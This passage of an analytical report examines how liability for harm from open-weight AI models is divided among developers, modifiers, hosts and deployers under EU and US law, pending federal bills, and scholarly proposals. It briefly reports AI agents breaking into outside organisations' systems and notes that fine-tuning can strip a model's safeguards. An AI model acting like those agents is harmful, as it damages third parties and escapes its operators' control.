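# Deployer Liability and Open-Weight AI Models: Effects on Release, Adoption and Safety

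## Open-weight models, the firms that use them, and what liability means

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. These numbers turn an input, such as a patient's question, into an output, such as an answer. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI have all released open-weight models. When a product built on such a model injures someone, courts and legislatures have to decide whether the cost falls on the developer that trained the model or on one of the companies between the developer and the injured person. Deployer liability places it on the organisation that built the model into a product or used it in its work. This rule may change how many developers release weights and how many firms use them, and both changes could affect safety.

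Lambert (2026), in the Harvard lecture *Open Language Models*, distinguishes open-weight models from open-source ones, which also come with their training data and code. Few well-known models include all of these. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases for *The state of open source AI* (2026) and found none with the account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires. A firm that downloads a model can therefore test how it behaves but usually cannot check what it was trained on.

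### From the developer to the patient

A small firm that sells clinics a chatbot for patients' questions might build on MedGemma, Google's collection of open models for medical text and images, instead of training its own model. MedGemma's developer page lists patient interviewing and triage among the possible uses. As the developer, Google chose the training data, tested the model before release and wrote the documentation. It also tells adopters to validate the model on their own use case before putting it into production, which leaves much of the testing to them.

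A modifier may come next, such as a company that retrains the model on records of calls to a nurses' helpline and passes the new version on. This retraining, known as fine-tuning, takes far less money and skill than training from scratch. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) warn in *Beyond Release* that fine-tuning can override a model's safeguards even when the person doing it means no harm.

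In early 2025 Solaiman and colleagues estimated that the chips needed to run Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model, cost $200,000 or more, although the smallest models run on a personal computer. A small firm that wants a large model will often rent it from a host, a company that runs open-weight models on its own machines and sells access. The host picks the version, decides whether to compress it to save money (which can reduce accuracy) and sets up the software that runs it. AI Beat (2026) reported that Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, traced a significant share of its support tickets to hosts that ran its model incorrectly. Moonshot published a tool for checking hosts.

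The small firm is the deployer. It writes the chatbot's instructions, adds filters, and decides which patients may use it and whether a nurse reads the answers. It can also switch the product off. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a 2024 workshop with the software platform GitHub, assigns the deployer similar tasks: adding safety measures for the particular use, monitoring users, and providing a channel for reporting incidents. The patient controls only what to type and whether to follow the advice.

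Suppose the chatbot tells a patient with chest pain to rest and wait until Monday. The patient knows only the name on the screen, but several parties could be at fault. The developer's training data may have included too few such cases. The modifier may have made the model less likely to send people to hospital, the host may have compressed the model too far, or the deployer may have left out an obvious rule about chest pain. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of AI supply chains that uses health care as its example, argues that remedies are hard to get partly because these chains lack the modularity and redundancy that let other industries isolate and correct a failure.

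The deployer may be the party least able to find the fault. Deployers are often smaller and less technically capable than developers, according to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), yet they adapt the model for the setting in which the harm occurs. They also depend on the developer for information about the model's limits, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes of firms that build on general-purpose models. One company can hold several roles. A firm that downloads MedGemma, fine-tunes it and runs it on its own machines is the modifier, host and deployer, and the only company upstream is Google, which developed the model.

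The EU's AI Act divides the roles differently. Under its definitions, a firm that puts a system on the market under its own name is a "provider", and whoever uses the system under its own authority is a "deployer". *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) applies these definitions to a large set of AI incidents. Under the Act, the chatbot firm would be a provider and the clinic a deployer. Both are deployers in the broader sense of the word, which includes anyone who builds a model into a product or uses it at work.

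### What a closed developer keeps and an open one gives up

The same firm could build its chatbot on a closed model, which customers reach only through a service that the developer or a licensed partner controls. OpenAI charges customers by usage under its services agreement and licenses them to build its models into their own applications. Anthropic's usage policy, as copied in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026), provides for monitoring and for throttling, suspending or ending the access of customers who break the rules. A closed developer therefore has a continuing contract with its customers, some view of how they use the model and a way to stop them. It also charges a fee, so if it expects to pay damages, it can raise its price and spread the cost over all its customers.

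A developer that releases weights has none of this by default. The NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, described the consequences in its report on open models. Users can alter the model in ways the developer never anticipated. They can also run it on their own machines without sending the developer any data, which hospitals and banks may want for confidentiality. The developer cannot take the model back, because even if a repository such as Hugging Face removes the files, people who already have them can share them by other means. The French company Mistral released one model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central point of control.

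A licence can restore some of the terms that are missing by default. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3, quoted in Willison (2026), *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, requires large hosts to sign a separate agreement before any commercial use. The threshold is $20 million in revenue over twelve months, counting affiliates. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use*, which covers its medical models, goes further. It makes users solely responsible for the outputs and bars them from using the models in any way that could lead a health regulator to treat Google as the manufacturer of a medical device. Google also reserves a right to restrict use that breaks the terms, remotely or otherwise. It is unclear how Google would do this on a clinic's own server, and Partnership on AI doubts that such licences are easy to enforce once copies circulate.

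Hosting also narrows the contrast with closed models. A firm that rents an open-weight model from a host has a supplier that charges it, signs a contract with it and can see its traffic, much as a closed developer would. But the firm can change hosts and keep the same model. When Willison wrote about Kimi K3 on the day of its release, seven companies already offered it through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price.

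### The gap in capability, and the rush to adopt

How much a firm loses by choosing an open-weight model depends on how far such models trail closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this gap in days. He took each leading open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests, then found when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. As Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores sooner with models they kept private, so these figures are lower bounds on the gap with all closed models, released or not.

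Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026 on its own index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with secret questions. One plausible reason is that developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. Three to six months is a fair summary for general use, but the lag is likely longer on unfamiliar tasks.

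Many products do not need the best model. Gillin (2026), in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, quotes the head of one business-software company who gets almost the same accuracy from open-weight and closed models on routine company tasks. Gillin also reports that the open-weight share of traffic through Vercel's AI gateway, a service that routes requests to many different models, rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. Customers of such a service can switch models unusually easily, so the share across the whole market has probably changed less. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both.

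Open models nonetheless reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones in that survey. Developers complained most about the cost of infrastructure (27%) and about security, privacy or compliance (26%); only 17% said that the models performed too poorly. The survey did not list legal liability as a separate obstacle, so it cannot show how much liability already affects adoption. The complaints do show that a firm choosing open weights takes on work that a closed vendor would otherwise do, and any new liability would come on top of that work.

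### The basic ideas of liability

Liability has two aims, compensation and deterrence. Compensation moves the cost of an injury from the victim to another party, ideally one who can bear it. Deterrence gives that party a reason to prevent the injury. A rule can serve one aim well and the other badly. For example, a public fund that paid every injured patient in full would achieve compensation without deterring anyone from causing injuries.

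Under negligence law, a party must pay for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it must pay even if it was careful, although in product law the victim usually still has to prove that the product was defective.

Suppose a $20,000 round of testing would cut the yearly chance of a $1 million injury from 5% to 1%. Expected harm would fall by $40,000, twice the cost of the test, so a court would probably call a firm that skipped it careless. Negligence and strict liability both encourage the test, but they differ in who bears the $10,000 of expected harm that remains after it. Patients bear it under negligence, while the firm bears it under strict liability, at least where the injury comes from a defect. Strict liability may therefore lead a careful firm with thin profits to decide that the product is not worth selling.

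Joint liability lets the victim collect the whole sum from any one of several responsible parties, which can then try to recover the others' shares. An injured patient therefore doesn't have to find out whether the developer, modifier, host or deployer made the mistake. But a rich developer can end up paying the shares of other responsible firms that can't afford them.

An indemnity is a contractual promise by one party to cover another's legal losses. In its *Service terms*, OpenAI promises to protect its API customers, the firms that build on its models, against claims that the output infringes someone's intellectual property. Google's terms for its open medical models instead require the user to protect Google, including against claims over injuries that result from the user's use of the models. Neither promise binds the patient, who signed nothing and may sue whomever the law allows.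 If a patient sued Google and won, the indemnity would entitle Google to recover its losses from the chatbot firm. Between the two companies, Google's contract therefore already does much of what deployer liability would do by law.

However, a firm may be judgment-proof, meaning that it has too few assets to pay the damages a court would award. If the firm in the example had only $200,000 in assets and no insurance, the test would reduce its expected payments by just $8,000, and the firm would not buy the test based on cost alone.

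### Effects on release and effects on use

A new liability rule can chill, concentrate or redirect the use of open-weight models. Suppose fifty firms sell patient-advice chatbots built on these models. The rule chills use if twenty of the firms withdraw their products and the clinics that used them go back to telephone lines. It concentrates use if patients consult chatbots as often as before but five large companies, with lawyers and insurance, now supply them all. It redirects use if the firms stay in business but change how they operate, for instance by moving to a closed model or to a host that keeps better records, or by no longer serving children.

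These effects can occur together. If thirty small firms all switch to the same closed vendor, the rule has both redirected them and concentrated the supply of models. Download counts can't be used to distinguish the effects, because downloads of open weights would drop whether clinics gave up chatbots or switched to closed models. The results for patients would be quite different, however. Whether they are safer depends on what replaced the old product, and they would be poorly served by, for example, a telephone line that nobody answers.

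Developers decide whether to release a model's weights, while other firms decide whether to adopt it, and one liability rule can push the two decisions in opposite directions. If only the deployer is liable, a developer risks less by publishing its weights and may publish more of them, but each firm downstream has more to lose by using them. Making the developer liable instead could reduce releases and leave firms more confident about using the models that are released. The two decisions also affect each other over time, since a developer that releases weights to win customers for its own hosting service gains little if no one is willing to build on them.

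Liability rules that discourage release also differ in timing from rules that discourage adoption. The NTIA observes that restrictions on release work best on models that are not yet out, because nobody can recall a model once it is released. A liability rule that discourages release likewise leaves every existing model in circulation, while one that discourages adoption can immediately change what firms do with those models.

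### Measuring the effect of a rule

Adoption of open weights rose so fast in 2026 that a simple comparison of before and after would mislead. Almost any rule that took effect that spring would seem to have encouraged it. Economists often deal with this problem by difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar group that the rule did not touch. Suppose that one state adopts deployer liability and its neighbour does not, and that researchers count the share of clinics with an open-weight chatbot in each (the figures are again invented):

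| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State with the rule | 40% | 44% | +4 points |
| State without the rule | 30% | 42% | +12 points |

Use grew by 4 points in the first state, but the neighbour's figures suggest that it would have grown by 12 points without the rule. The estimated effect of the rule is therefore 4 minus 12, a loss of 8 points. A before-and-after study would instead attribute the 4-point rise to the rule. The different starting levels, 40% and 30%, do not in themselves bias the estimate, because the method compares changes.

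The estimate assumes that the two states would have moved in parallel without the rule. Researchers cannot observe that directly, so they check whether the states moved together in earlier years and look for other events that affected only one of them. Spillovers are harder to deal with. If chatbot firms respond to the rule by leaving the first state and signing up clinics in its neighbour, the rule causes part of the neighbour's growth, and the estimate overstates how much use has been lost nationwide.

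## What current law and pending bills assign to deployers and developers

In both the EU and the US, a patient harmed by following a chatbot's advice can sue the firm that supplied the chatbot. The patient may also be able to sue the developer that released the model's weights, but this is much less certain. In the EU, it depends largely on the developer's licence and on whether the developer released the model in the course of its business. In the US, it depends on doctrines that courts developed for suppliers of valves, chemicals and asbestos and have rarely applied to AI.

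### Europe's new product liability law

The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. It replaces a 1985 law that left unclear whether software was a product. The new directive covers software, including AI systems, whether it is installed or used through the cloud. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, and a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. An on-screen notice telling patients to consult a doctor would therefore not be enough to protect the chatbot firm.

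Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write these rules into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The directive covers products placed on the market after that date, according to a European Parliament summary. The 1985 law still governs older products, so the new rules are untested in court. The cut-off matters for open weights because they stay in circulation for years. A chatbot launched in 2027 on a model released in 2025 falls under the new rules, but the model itself may not. A product is placed on the market when it is first made available in the EU, and a court would have to decide whether a new download of an old model counts.

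Only natural persons can claim compensation under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work. A patient whose heart attack went untreated could claim, for example. Financial loss, breach of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves, so a job applicant whom a model unfairly screened out would need to rely on another law.

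Most deployers count as manufacturers. The term includes anyone who develops a product, has one made, or puts their own name on it, so the chatbot firm qualifies. A clinic that offers its patients another firm's chatbot does not qualify unless it presents the chatbot as its own. If the clinic does not qualify, a claim against it would usually rest on national negligence law. A host might qualify as the maker of a component, since components include digital services that a product needs in order to work.

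If a defective component makes a product defective, the directive lets the injured person claim the whole sum from the maker of the product or the maker of the component. The chatbot firm is therefore liable for a defective model even if the firm itself had no means of finding the defect. It can escape liability if the most advanced knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, though member states may remove this defence for some products. The developer can defend itself by proving that the defect lay in the chatbot's design, for example in the missing rule about chest pain.

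A developer can also avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after release. A closed vendor often cannot use this defence, because it stays responsible for software within its control, and the ability to supply updates counts as control. A developer that publishes weights cannot update the copies on other people's machines, so it may be better placed than a closed vendor when problems appear later. However, under the directive a manufacturer also has control if it "authorises or consents to" a modification, and an open licence gives everyone permission to modify. Read literally, this could make a developer liable for changes made by strangers. Legislators probably did not have model licences in mind, but a claimant could still rely on this wording.

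Licence terms cannot reduce what the patient may claim, but companies can still dispute who finally pays, mostly under national law. The directive allows a manufacturer to agree by contract to give up its right to recover from a small software supplier. National courts would have to decide whether Google could enforce its indemnity against a European chatbot firm.

The rules on proof may matter as much as the rules on who is liable. The patient must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court will presume a defect if the defendant withholds relevant evidence. It will also presume one if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that a defect is likely. The defendant may rebut either presumption. A firm that built on downloaded weights could struggle to do so, since the best evidence would concern training data and tests it has never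 seen. A closed vendor's customer may have the same problem, but it can at least ask the vendor, with which it has a contract.

### Do open weights escape?

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. When a manufacturer builds such software into a commercial product, the manufacturer, not the software's author, is liable for defects in the software. For weights that qualify, EU product law in effect already makes the deployer liable. If a university published a medical model without charge or conditions and the chatbot firm used it, an injured patient could claim under the directive only from the firm.

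Many well-known models probably do not qualify for the exclusion. The directive describes free and open-source software as software whose source code is openly shared and which anyone may use, modify and redistribute. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 and Google's terms for its medical models restrict use. No court has yet decided whether models with such terms can qualify.

The closest official guidance concerns a similar phrase in the AI Act, which regulates AI systems and the models inside them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which models count as open-source under that Act. In them the European Commission lists terms that disqualify a licence:

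- a limit to research or non-commercial use
- a ban on passing the model on
- an extra licence for anyone above a certain number of users
- a separate commercial licence for particular uses

Proportionate safety restrictions are acceptable. Kimi K3's revenue threshold for hosts looks much like the third item, which suggests the licence would fail. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* states that the guidelines are not binding and apply only to the AI Act, so a court deciding a product liability case could follow their reasoning or ignore it.

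The developer must also have supplied the model outside a commercial activity, so a permissive licence alone is not enough. The directive counts free supply as commercial if it has a business character, such as giving away products in a sponsoring campaign. Uploading software to an open repository is not commercial in itself, and supply by a non-profit organisation usually isn't either. Supply for a price is commercial, and so is supply in exchange for personal data, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security or compatibility.

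A typical company release falls between these cases because the weights are free, but the developer hopes they will bring customers to its paid hosting service. Under the AI Act, the European Commission does not treat optional paid services as monetisation as long as the model remains free to use. The Product Liability Directive has a different test that seems broader, so a developer could be exempt under the Act and still be liable for a defective model.

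A developer could still argue that weights are merely information, which the directive does not treat as a product. This argument seems weak, because intangible items can be components and anyone who develops software, including an AI system, counts as a manufacturer. A claimant could also argue that a model's "source code" includes its training code and data, in which case almost no well-known model would qualify for the exclusion.

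Developers with restrictive licences will probably share liability with the firms that build on their models, while non-profit developers with permissive licences will probably escape it. Companies that use permissive licences could be liable or exempt.

### Modifiers under two different tests

Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, counts as its manufacturer. A company that retrains a model on calls to a nurses' helpline may therefore take on the original developer's role. Where product safety law has no test of its own, a modification is substantial, regardless of the work involved, if it meets two conditions. It must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and it must create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard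 or raise the level of risk.

A modifier can avoid liability by proving that the defect is in a part of the product that the modification did not affect. This defence suits refurbished appliances better than neural networks, because retraining a model on one subject can alter its behaviour on others and affect its safeguards.

Under its AI Act guidelines, the European Commission treats someone who modifies a general-purpose model as the provider of a new one only if the change is significant. Its indicative test is whether the modifier used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of data. If the original was trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), a modifier retraining the whole model in one pass through the data would therefore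 need about 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. The records of 100,000 helpline calls, at 1,500 tokens each, come to 150 million tokens, less than one thirty-thousandth of that.

The Commission expects few modifiers to reach the threshold at present. Those who reach it have to document only their own changes, unless the original model is one with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models, which brings further duties. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who must ensure that a modification below the threshold complies. The law firm worries that the model's documentation could go out of date with nobody obliged to correct it.

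The helpline modifier would therefore have almost no obligations as a model provider under the AI Act, yet might be strictly liable as a manufacturer if the retraining made the model less likely to direct people to hospital. A modifier that judged its legal exposure by the Commission's threshold could seriously underestimate it.

Under the Act, a deployer also becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose, according to the European Commission's *Article 25*. Emergency patient triage is one such purpose, so a clinic that began using a general chatbot for it would take on a provider's duties. The original provider must then share documentation and known failure modes, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

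This rule may also affect liability, because the Product Liability Directive adopts any definition of substantial modification found in product safety law. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), the EU's AI Office is still writing guidelines on the term.

### The AI Act's exemptions, and a directive that never passed

Regulators enforce the AI Act through orders and fines, and the Act does not itself compensate anyone. But a breach of it can help someone claiming damages, because a court presumes a product is defective when it breaches mandatory safety rules designed to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. CERRE reports that legislators have postponed the rules for high-risk systems to late 2027 or 2028, which delays this help for claimants.

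The Act's open-source exemption for AI systems is narrow. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* quotes the relevant article, which exempts systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, prohibited, or subject to certain transparency duties. The exemption would therefore not cover a triage chatbot.

Model developers get a different exemption. The European Commission excuses a developer from writing technical documentation for regulators and for firms that build on the model if the licence is truly open, the developer charges nothing, and the weights, architecture and usage information are public. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25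 computing operations, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took nearly four times as many.

Because of the exemption, deployers of smaller open models may receive less documentation than a closed vendor's customers, although they need it more if a patient sues. A provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with its model supplier on the information and help the supplier will give. Article 25 waives this requirement for open-source tools but expressly keeps it for general-purpose models. It is unclear how a firm that only downloaded the files would obtain such an agreement.

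The AI Act normally requires a developer outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it, and the Product Liability Directive lets an injured person sue a foreign manufacturer's authorised representative. The Act's open-source exemption removes the duty to appoint one. If a Chinese or US model meets the exemption's conditions, a European patient may therefore have no local defendant on the developer's side, even if the developer itself is liable.

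The Commission had planned a second liability law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped claimants in negligence cases by giving them access to evidence and letting courts presume causation in some circumstances. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the Commission proposed the directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want it back, while the centre-right member who led work on amending the AI Act says that Europe needs no more rules.

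The division only partly follows party lines. In Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that works on AI governance, lists the centre-right member Axel Voss among those pointing to gaps in the law. For now, a patient who wants to sue a clinic for careless use of AI must rely on ordinary national law.

### Component suppliers in American law

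The US has no general federal statute on liability for AI, so state courts apply the common law of negligence and product liability. Abraham and Sharkey argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that this works better than many scholars assume. A court can ask whether a company behaved reasonably, or whether a product's design was defective, without knowing what happened inside the model. They also think no single rule will suit every use of AI.

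An early question is whether weights are a product. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of US law that many courts consult, defines products mainly as tangible goods but can include things closely analogous to them. It covers goods that a company gives away to promote other commercial activity, which might describe free weights that advertise a paid hosting service. If a court did not treat weights as a product, the patient would have to prove negligence.

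If weights are a product, the component-parts doctrine limits the developer's liability. Under the Restatement, a component supplier is liable for harm from a finished product only if the component was itself defective and the defect caused the harm, or if the supplier took a substantial part in integrating the component into the product's design and that integration made the product defective. The maker of a non-defective valve, for example, is not liable for a badly designed boiler just because it supplied the valve.

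A general-purpose model resembles a basic material in some respects, since it has thousands of uses and the buyer chooses among them. A developer could argue that handling chest pain badly does not by itself make such a model defective, and that the firm that chose it for patients is at fault. This argument is much weaker for MedGemma, which Google itself suggests for triage.

The participation test generally favours open developers, because someone who uploads files and has no contact with the users plays no part in designing their products. General technical advice alone doesn't count as substantial participation. But a developer that worked closely with a hospital to adapt its model for the wards might meet the test, so the doctrine gives developers a reason to avoid working closely with the people who most need their help. Congress gave suppliers of implant materials stronger protection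 in the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998.

The sophisticated-purchaser doctrine covers only the duty to warn. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), an asbestos case, the California Supreme Court held that a supplier can discharge its duty to warn end users if it meets two conditions. It must either warn its direct buyer adequately or sell to a buyer that it knows is aware, or should be aware, of the specific danger. It must also reasonably rely on that buyer to pass on warnings to the people who will encounter the product.

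This doctrine offers limited help to developers who release model weights. A hospital group with its own AI team may well count as sophisticated, but a developer that lets anyone download its model usually doesn't know who the buyer is, and would find it hard to show that it reasonably relied on a stranger. Clear documentation improves the developer's position. But even an expert buyer cannot be expected to know about a flaw that only the developer could have seen in the training data, and the doctrine is no defense to a claim that the model's design was defective.

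A federal court in Florida considered related issues in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), which a mother brought after her 14-year-old son's suicide. The judge let product liability claims go forward against the chatbot company and against Google, which the mother accused of supplying a component and helping to integrate it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court did not rule on whether either company was liable. The case concerned a closed service, and a developer that had only published weights would have a better argument that it took no part in the integration.

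### Deployers in court and in state statutes

The clearest ruling against a deployer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. A chatbot on the airline's website wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement fare after travelling. The airline argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's statements. The tribunal described this as treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity and rejected the argument. It found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

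The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. It also did not need to consider who had trained the model. The case makes it harder for a deployer to blame its software, but it offers no guidance on how a deployer and a developer should divide the cost.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, rules out a similar excuse. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law applies to every company in the supply chain, including open-weight developers. It creates no new grounds for suing, and it preserves other defences, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. Under AB 316, the chatbot firm could still argue that Google's training of the model was at fault.

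Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Only the state's attorney general could enforce it, so it gave injured people no new right to sue. In 2025 legislators postponed its start from February 2026 to 30 June 2026.

### The federal proposals of 2026

Federal politicians turned to liability in the autumn of 2026, after AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems. Their proposals mostly concern developers, and none would hold only deployers liable.

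The Trump administration prefers to rely on existing law. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks support making developers financially responsible and consider existing liability law more effective than new rules. On 9 October, the administration's AI task force warned developers that they must disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. But legal experts told Eastland that existing law may be too weak for this purpose. There are also few precedents on whether the developer or the deployer pays, so the policy leaves this question, the main one for open weights, to the courts.

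Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a bill that would make both operators and developers of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). A firm running an agent on downloaded weights would probably be an operator. It is harder to say whether the developer of those weights should also face criminal charges, particularly if someone else had removed the safeguards. The bill concerns hacking, so it would not cover bad medical advice.

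Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act focuses on developers. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm. It is fairly clear whose agent caused the harm when the model is a closed service, but an agent built on open weights might belong to the developer that trained the model or to the firm that gave it tools and deployed it. Much will therefore depend on how the bill defines its terms.

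Senate Majority Leader John Thune is negotiating a broader bill with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in mid-September that the bill would create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of certain unsafe models, subject to challenge in court. The negotiators had not yet published a text.

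The Senate bill would apply only to the most capable models, so the best open-weight models, which trail the closed ones by some months, might fall outside it. The draft would also override state AI laws. If the override covered ordinary tort law as applied to AI, it could remove the basis of most claims that Americans can now bring against deployers.

| Rule | Liable or responsible party | Treatment of open weights | Status |
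|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers of products and components, including substantial modifiers | Excludes free and open-source software supplied non-commercially; the firm that builds it in is liable | Adopted; covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026; untested |
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers, through regulation and not damages | Lighter duties for openly licensed models without systemic risk | Partly in force; high-risk rules postponed to late 2027 or 2028 |
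| EU AI Liability Directive | Parties at fault under national law | No special rule for open weights in the proposal | Withdrawn in 2025 |
| US component-parts and sophisticated-purchaser doctrines | Usually the maker of the finished product; the supplier in limited cases | May protect developers that only publish weights | Established for physical goods; largely untested for AI |
| California AB 316 | No new liability; bars one defence for developers, modifiers and users | Same rule for open and closed models | In force since January 2026 |
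| Colorado AI Act, as passed in 2024 | Developers and deployers, through the attorney general | Depends on whether the developer's model is part of a high-risk system | Start postponed in 2025 to 30 June 2026 |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Operators and developers of agents, for hacking | A firm running downloaded weights is probably an operator | Introduced |
| CLAIM Act | Developers | Depends on whose agent a downloaded model becomes | Draft, October 2026 |
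| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar bill | Developers of the most advanced models | Depends on where the capability threshold falls | Under negotiation, September 2026 |
| Administration's approach | Developers, under existing law | Left to the courts | Policy position |

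## Three positions on who should answer for harm

Legislators have mostly left open how the developers and deployers of open-weight models should divide the cost of an injury. Legal scholars, economists and people in the industry have proposed three answers. One group would hold deployers mainly liable, because they decide what a model does and who uses it. Another would also hold developers liable if they release weights carelessly. The third would protect developers from some lawsuits and rely more on standards and certification. The groups overlap. Few people in any of them think developers should never be liable, and much of the disagreement is about what a developer must have done wrong to be liable.

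### Liability for the firm that chooses the use

In *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, written while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) wanted to use liability for much of what the Act handles through rules set in advance. Their scheme depends on whether the problem came from outside events, such as a change in the world that made the data out of date, or from people's behaviour, such as an attempt to trick the system. It also depends on whether the system stays much the same once deployed or keeps changing.

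| Source of the problem | System deployed once | System updated continually |
|---|---|---|
| Outside events | Developer liable | Developer liable |
| People's behaviour | Deployer liable | Both liable |

Their example of a system deployed once is a camera that reads number plates at a car park. If the country changes the layout of its plates, the developer should supply an updated system. If a driver gets in with a fake plate, the car park's operator should bear the loss. Liability is harder to divide for a chat system that keeps learning from its users, because the developer and the deployer both shape the system. Both should therefore be liable if, for instance, an attacker feeds it biased data.

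Kretschmer and colleagues would place liability for open-source models "first and foremost" on the deployer who adapts the model for a specific purpose, since the adaptation triggers the risk. By this reasoning, the chatbot firm should answer for any harm to the patient with chest pain, because it turned a general model into a source of medical advice. They also worry that heavy liability on developers could favour large firms, which can bear legal risk more easily, and slow work in new areas.

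However, their scheme still holds developers liable in some cases. They would hold the developer of a chat system liable for problems with languages that are scarce in its training data, and a shortage of chest-pain cases looks like the same kind of gap. They also think developers should escape liability only if they disclose enough about their inputs. Few developers of well-known open-weight models publish their training data, so many would probably fail this condition. And they concede that the last firm in the chain may have neither the knowledge nor the power to correct a fault.

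Dries Buytaert reaches a similar position in *Responsibility follows control* (2026), drawing on his experience as the founder of Drupal, free open-source software for running websites. He argues that if someone uses Drupal to run a fraudulent site, the site's owner is responsible for the fraud, but the Drupal project is responsible for how it handles reports of security flaws. The project keeps a flaw private until a fix is ready, then publishes the fix and tells site owners to upgrade.

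Applied to AI, this makes the developer answerable for training, testing, documentation and the decision to release. The deployer, the company that builds the product, is answerable for what the model can access and do. For example, a model may propose deleting an article from a website, but the surrounding software determines whether it has permission, whether the deletion can be undone and whether a person must approve it first. In a clinic, the equivalent check is a nurse who reads the chatbot's answer before the patient does. A deployer can often prevent a model's mistake from causing an injury, even if it does not know why the model made the mistake.

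Buytaert once wanted a software equivalent of the US drug regulator, but now prefers the way governments regulate driving. Carmakers certify that their vehicles meet safety standards, drivers pass a test, and in many US states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. He would let a government block a model's release only if the release would make mass-casualty or similar harm much easier to cause and blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model had reached that point, though he expected one to.

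Several parties usually control something that could have prevented an injury, and he accepts that they may share responsibility. He doesn't say how they should split the cost of compensation, or whether a deployer that took every reasonable precaution should still pay.

The AI researcher Andrew Ng took a stricter deployer-first view in 2024, arguing that liability should attach only to specific applications, not to the underlying models. US policy on ordinary software has leaned the same way. The Biden administration's 2023 cybersecurity strategy proposed making companies liable for insecure products, but exempted open-source developers whose components are used in someone else's commercial product.

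### Why a free release might still be careless

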